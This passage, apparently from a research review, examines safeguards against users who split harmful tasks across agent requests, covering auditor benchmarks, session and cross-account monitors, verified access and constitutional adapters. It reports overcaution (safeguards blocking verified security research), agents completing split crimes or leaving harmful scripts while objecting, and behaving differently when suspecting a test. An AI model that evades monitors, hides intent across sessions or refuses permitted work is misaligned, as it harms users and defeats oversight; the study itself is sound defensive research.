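| Help with the crime (h) | 98.6 | 88.2 |
| Scale of possible harm (c) | 65.7 | 83.7 |
| Harm & Risk Score | 82.1 | 85.9 |

The combined score rose by less than 4 points, while h fell by 10 and c rose by 18. Song and Qi attribute the rise in c to more complete artifacts, which a realistic context let Haiku build. That is plausible, but more complete artifacts should also have raised h, since they should be more helpful. Because h started at 98.6 and had little room to rise, some of its fall could be chance, though probably not all of it.

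The surroundings may also have influenced the judge, who reads the whole session. The same script for moving money looks more dangerous among a large company's files than in an empty folder. To separate the two effects, a researcher could take the files that Haiku made in the prepared workplace and have the judge score them without seeing the workplace.

The agents may also have recognised the test, and the paper gives no figures on this. A model that suspects a test may behave better, but with refusals already at zero, the more important possibility is that an agent helped, for example by planning a fraud, because it thought nothing was real.

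Two results make this explanation less likely for Haiku. It refused all 300 direct requests, even though the applications were emulated there too, and it still refused nothing when the surroundings became more realistic. Neither result rules the explanation out, because a long session gives an agent more time to notice that something is artificial. Researchers could look for signs of suspicion in the agent's recorded reasoning, or ask it at the end of a session whether it thought the user was real.

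### Whether the pieces still add up to the crime

When a user splits a task, their goal stays the same, but the agent can comply with every request in the final list without meeting that goal. For example, the student with the forbidden assignment might meet several refusals and end up with a tutorial on the method and a few practice exercises, but still have nothing to submit.

ANCHOR guards against drift from the original task more carefully in its single-message tests than in its long sessions. When an auditor model rewords a whole task, another model rates from 0 to 10 how well the new version matches the original, and the auditor uses the original unless a version scores above 8. In a long session, the same kind of rating compares each reworded request with an item on the auditor's to-do list. But the auditor can also rewrite the rest of the list after a refusal, and the paper describes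 no step that compares the new list with the original crime. The list could therefore drift towards something milder even if each request matches its item.

Haiku's high grades for help are evidence against such drift, but the judge's instructions begin by stating that the user requested a harmful task, which may lead it to mistake an ordinary database for evidence of a crime. The task card for the $133,000 case suggests that drift in the other direction is also possible.

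As a control, researchers could have an honest user request similar databases, scripts and documents for a legitimate project, and give the results to the same judge with the same instructions. If those sessions also scored in the nineties, the grade would mostly reflect the label. People could also look at only the files and say what they could be used for. If they named the original crime or something close to it, the auditor had obtained the help it sought.

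## Safeguards that judge a whole session

The judge models in these audits read a session after it has ended. A provider could have a similar judge read the session while the agent works and step in once there is enough evidence. That evidence could come from the latest request, the conversation so far, the files the agent produces, other sessions and accounts, and the user's verified identity.

### The single request

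A request filter checks each message before the agent acts on it, and some filters check the replies too. This is fast and takes little compute because there is little to read, and the provider doesn't have to store anything. But a filter will miss a request that is harmful only in combination with others.

Talokar and colleagues tested two filters against STING, their persistent attacker. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, checked the user's messages for signs of a jailbreak. OpenAI's moderation service checked both the messages and the replies. The researchers also tried a safety prompt, a standing instruction to the agent that costs about as little as a filter. The target was Qwen3-Next, and STING had up to five plans per task. The AgentHarm scores in English changed as follows:

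| Safeguard | Harmful tasks, many turns | Harmless tasks, one message |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | −3.8% | −1.5% |
| Moderation service | −12.5% | 0.0% |
| Safety prompt | −38.9% | −5.7% |

These are relative changes. Qwen3-Next scored 67.8 on the harmful tasks without a safeguard, so the safety prompt lowered its score to about 41, which is still above the 35.1 it scored on single harmful requests with no safeguard. Prompt Guard probably had so little effect because STING's messages look like ordinary work rather than tricks.

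The safety prompt offers the best trade-off of the three safeguards. Across seven languages, it cut scores on harmful tasks by an average of 37.3% and on harmless tasks by 5.8%. But the harmless tasks were all single messages, so the test doesn't show how much legitimate work the prompt would disrupt in a long session.

Irregular proposes judging a request by its technical content and ignoring the user's stated purpose. The false claims of permission that Cisco Talos found in attackers' logs would then have no effect, but neither would an honest tester's true claim. Irregular acknowledges that its rules may miss a task that the user has split up.

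### The running conversation

A sequential monitor is a second model that rereads the conversation as it grows. Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed such monitors in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025) and built a dataset by adapting harmful agent tasks from AgentHarm and splitting them into parts that look harmless.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) used that dataset for a new test in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. A language model wrote the agent's side of each conversation and invented the tool results, producing 582 harmful sessions and 583 harmless ones. The monitors then read each session piece by piece and rated how suspicious it was from 1 to 10.

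A monitor that flags everything catches every harmful session, so Pramod and colleagues compared monitors at settings that flagged at most 10% of harmless sessions. They also recorded whether the first flag fell inside the "harm window", which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the step that carries out the overall goal.

| What the monitor reads | What it rates | Harmful sessions flagged | First flag in the harm window |
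|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation so far | The combined intent of the tasks | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that another model picks out | The quoted evidence | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Having the safeguard read the whole conversation cut the share of harmful sessions that it missed from 21.6% to about 5%. This is good evidence for looking beyond the latest message. One of Yueh-Han's own prompts did about as well, flagging 94.4% of harmful sessions, but only 13.6% of its first flags fell inside the window.

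Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, during preparatory steps. Pramod and colleagues count these as failures because they interrupt an agent that hasn't yet done anything harmful. This seems a little harsh when the user is malicious. The researchers inspected 21 early flags, and only one came before any harmful content had appeared. The timing figures are also uncertain because they rely on a language model's labels for the start of each harm window. When the researchers fixed one model's settings on separate data, the share of its flags inside the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

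The monitors also flagged many sessions in which the agent behaved well. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful sessions but changed them so that the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, the monitors that rate actions still flagged 28–48% of these copies. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because no harm follows. But for a provider dealing with persistent users, a refused request is useful evidence about the next one, although an honest person who words a request badly leaves the same evidence.

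A 10% false-alarm rate is also much too high for automatic punishment. Suppose 1 in 1,000 sessions is harmful. Out of 100,000 sessions, the best monitor in the table would flag about 96 of the 100 harmful ones and up to 9,990 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged sessions would be harmful.

Rereading costs money as well. A monitor that rereads everything after each of 100 equally long messages processes 5,050 messages' worth of text instead of 100, although providers can reuse some of the computation. The agent also has to wait if the monitor must approve each action before it runs. The provider's model already processes the same text, which limits the loss of privacy, but the loss grows if employees read the flagged sessions.

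### The files the agent produces

A provider could also inspect the files the agent produces. This would catch an agent that objects in its closing message but leaves finished harmful scripts in the folder, as GPT-5.2 did twice in ANCHOR. It would miss parts that the user combines elsewhere, and documents that are fraudulent only because of facts outside the file.

Nobody seems to have published a test of artifact inspection as a live safeguard. The closest evidence is how Kothamasu and colleagues graded their split tasks. Fixed rules handled 74.9% of the checks. For another 13.3%, a program extracted a file and GPT-4o judged its content, for example whether a forged document was plausible. In a sample of 150 checks that relied on GPT-4o, the model agreed with one researcher 91.3% of the time.

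This is encouraging, but the grader was told which crime to look for, and a live safeguard wouldn't be. A 9% error rate would also produce many false alarms if most files came from honest users.

Inspecting files may be more intrusive than reading the conversation. A command-line agent can write a script that processes a customer database on the user's machine without the model reading the records. To inspect the output, the provider would have to collect data it otherwise wouldn't receive, or run the inspection on a machine the malicious user controls.

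### Other sessions and accounts

A user who opens a new session gives a conversation monitor a clean slate. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that connects sessions, even when they belong to different accounts. It works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each request for suspicion.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers.
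3. The system adds the request to a cluster of similar requests from all users.
4. When a single request looks suspicious enough, or a cluster has gathered enough suspicion, a language model reads the most suspicious items together and decides whether to block the request.

Several mildly suspicious requests can therefore trigger a review that none of them would trigger alone.

To test this, the researchers had one model split hacking exercises among helper agents that each saw only a small part. An ordinary monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed in one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over separate contexts. The researchers then hid the spread-out attacks among recorded harmless sessions:

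| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Connected | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Connected | 65.8% | 1.47% |

In this test, an attack counts as caught if the monitor blocks any one of its harmful requests, which may explain why even the ordinary monitor does better than 20%. Blocking a request doesn't stop a persistent user unless the provider also acts against the accounts. The connected monitor is clearly better, but it still missed a third of the attacks when there were 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Real traffic probably contains a larger share of honest users, and the connected monitor's advantage shrinks as that share grows.

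The second model reads only the rare suspicious cluster, so about 99% of requests see almost no extra delay and the cost stays down. The loss of privacy is a bigger drawback, since the provider has to keep excerpts of people's work and compare them with the work of strangers. This comparison could make two honest students look suspicious because they are doing the same security exercise.

Brown and colleagues also had six people spend two months trying to get past their monitor while able to see its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions. The attacks exposed two faults, which the researchers then addressed. Related requests could end up in separate clusters, and ambiguous old examples stayed in memory and caused false alarms. The monitor caught all 29 sessions that split a task within one conversation, and 528 of 644 (82%) in which the attacker tried to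 deceive the monitor itself.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks more often as related attempts built up across sessions, because attackers reused variants of the same approach. Persistence helps a user get past an agent that considers each attempt separately, but it gives more evidence to a monitor that keeps a record of earlier attempts. Brown and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem, since an attacker who works hard enough can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. The six people also attacked successive versions of the monitor, so the catch rates don't describe a single finished one.

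### Verified identity

Security professionals and criminals often need the same technical help, so the content of a request may not show which of them sent it. Providers therefore ask users for evidence of who they are through verified-access programmes, such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Verified users can do more security work before the provider's safeguards intervene.

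Verification addresses a question that the user's own answers couldn't settle in the Talos logs. But it shows only who opened the account, not what that person will do with the help or whether somebody else is using the login. Users also give up anonymity and have to wait for approval, and students and independent researchers may find it harder to qualify than large companies do.

Verifying an account doesn't stop safeguards from interrupting legitimate research either. *MobileCybench* reported 23 previously unknown vulnerabilities in mobile apps, 12 of which the apps' maintainers have validated. Its experiments used an account verified by Anthropic, yet Anthropic's safeguards intervened in 25.0% of the runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 42.4% of those with Opus 5, producing 86 refusals across 66 runs. In the 11 runs that still succeeded, the agent had saved its work before the block or continued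 afterwards, so the safeguards wouldn't have reliably stopped a criminal doing the same thing.

The researchers found no refusals by OpenAI's models, which also ran on a verified account. But those models ran in a different harness, which doesn't always display a provider's block, so the result is weak evidence that OpenAI's programme works better. The benchmark also has no runs on unverified accounts, so it can't show how many refusals verification prevented.

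### The price of blocking ordinary work

Most programmers run into these safeguards much less often. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on 89 command-line tasks to study how agents cope with company security restrictions. Their organisation hadn't enrolled in OpenAI's verified access. Provider safeguards flagged 98 of the 9,612 trials and ended 73 of them. In the runs without security restrictions, the safeguards lowered no model's success rate by more than 2.2 percentage points.

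The flags were concentrated in a few tasks, so the average rate is a poor guide to how often a particular user would be blocked. All 98 flags fell on 16 of the 89 tasks, and four tasks, including a protein-design problem and an exercise in breaking a cipher, accounted for 48 of them. A web developer might never see a block, while a biologist or security engineer could see them regularly. The high rates in *MobileCybench*, where all the work involves attacking software, fit this pattern.

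Counting refusals also misses a milder kind of intervention. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This happened with 29.9% of the requests in Fable 5's trials, while only 7 of its 801 trials ended in a refusal. An honest user still gets an answer, but from a different model than the one they chose.

OpenAI's safeguard stopped some attempts at a task and let identical ones through. The harness reconnected automatically after a block, and 25 of the 43 flagged GPT-5.6 Sol trials ran to completion. Being able to continue after a block is convenient for an honest programmer, but a check that varies between attempts gives a persistent user more chances unless the provider also counts the flags.

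### Making the model more cautious during a session

A provider can act on a flag without ending the session, for example by making the model more cautious. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, built a small add-on that does this, and the provider can adjust its strength.

Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 advice conversations and stories in which an AI acts on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of the values it wants Claude to have. It wrote a similar collection based on a handbook about careful work, with no ethical content. Lowet and Kurzeja trained one add-on on each collection and subtracted one from the other:

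new weights = W + α × (C − K)

W is the model's original weights, C is the change learned from the constitution, K is the change learned from the handbook, and α is the strength. The subtraction removes what the two collections share, such as their style, and is meant to leave the values. The training material contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks.

On Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, the add-on raised the share of successful defences by about 30 percentage points against two attacks that adapt over several turns. That was more than three times the gain from a simpler method that steers the model towards refusing. The add-on also raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points on tests designed to catch overcautious models, and made the model somewhat worse at coding and using tools, which command-line agents rely on.

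Lowet and Kurzeja also found that written safety instructions worked well in short conversations, but when they put a long unrelated text between the instruction and the attack, the model did worse than with no instruction at all. The add-on kept working despite the long text. STING's good result with a safety prompt came from conversations of at most ten turns, so it may not hold through a session of several hours.

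An adjustable safeguard would make a monitor's false alarms less disruptive. If a monitor flagged 10% of honest sessions and the add-on raised refusals there by 18 points, refusals across all honest sessions would rise by only 1.8 points. Ending every flagged session would cut off 10% of honest sessions. Lowet and Kurzeja suggest raising the add-on's strength for suspicious sessions, but they didn't test it together with a monitor. They tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the gains were smaller and less consistent in the other model families. They also didn't try attacks designed to defeat the add-on.

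### Train, monitor or restrict

Developers can train the agent to work out the user's purpose, add a separate monitor, or limit who gets access. Of these, only the training stays with the model wherever it runs. Five of the eight models in ANCHOR are open, and someone who runs one at home has no provider watching and no account to lose, although they could also retrain the model. The results with the safety prompt and the add-on show that a model's own caution can improve much without any outside check. But Claude Haiku 4.5 had a perfect record on direct requests and did not maintain it in ANCHOR's long sessions, and training can't let an agent see a session that isn't in its context.

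The evidence for monitors is stronger on split tasks, because they can read what the agent overlooks and connect work from several accounts. But misuse is rare, so most alarms from even an accurate monitor are false. Monitors also can't stop a user who moves to a model without safeguards, as one attacker in the Talos logs did.

Restricting access to verified users is the safeguard with the least measured support. None of these studies compares misuse by verified and unverified users, or tests whether an impostor could get verified. Restricting access makes sense for specialised help with hacking or biology, where relatively few people have a legitimate need. It would do little about the crimes in ANCHOR, where agents mostly did ordinary office and programming work, because a provider can't vet everyone who wants that kind of help.

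Researchers tested these safeguards against very different opponents. Brown's monitor faced people who could study it for two months. The safety prompt and the add-on faced automated attackers that adapted to the model's replies but not to the safeguard's design. Pramod and colleagues scored their monitors on fixed transcripts and warn that the results do not show how robust the monitors are against a deliberate adversary.

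Nobody seems to have run ANCHOR's auditor against an agent with a session monitor switched on. Haiku's sessions were long enough to give a monitor plenty of material, so a test should measure how much of the crime the agent had finished when the monitor first raised a justified flag. The researchers should tell the auditor when the monitor has blocked it and let it change its approach. They should also run honest projects of the same length through the same monitor, because otherwise a monitor could get a perfect score by blocking every session.
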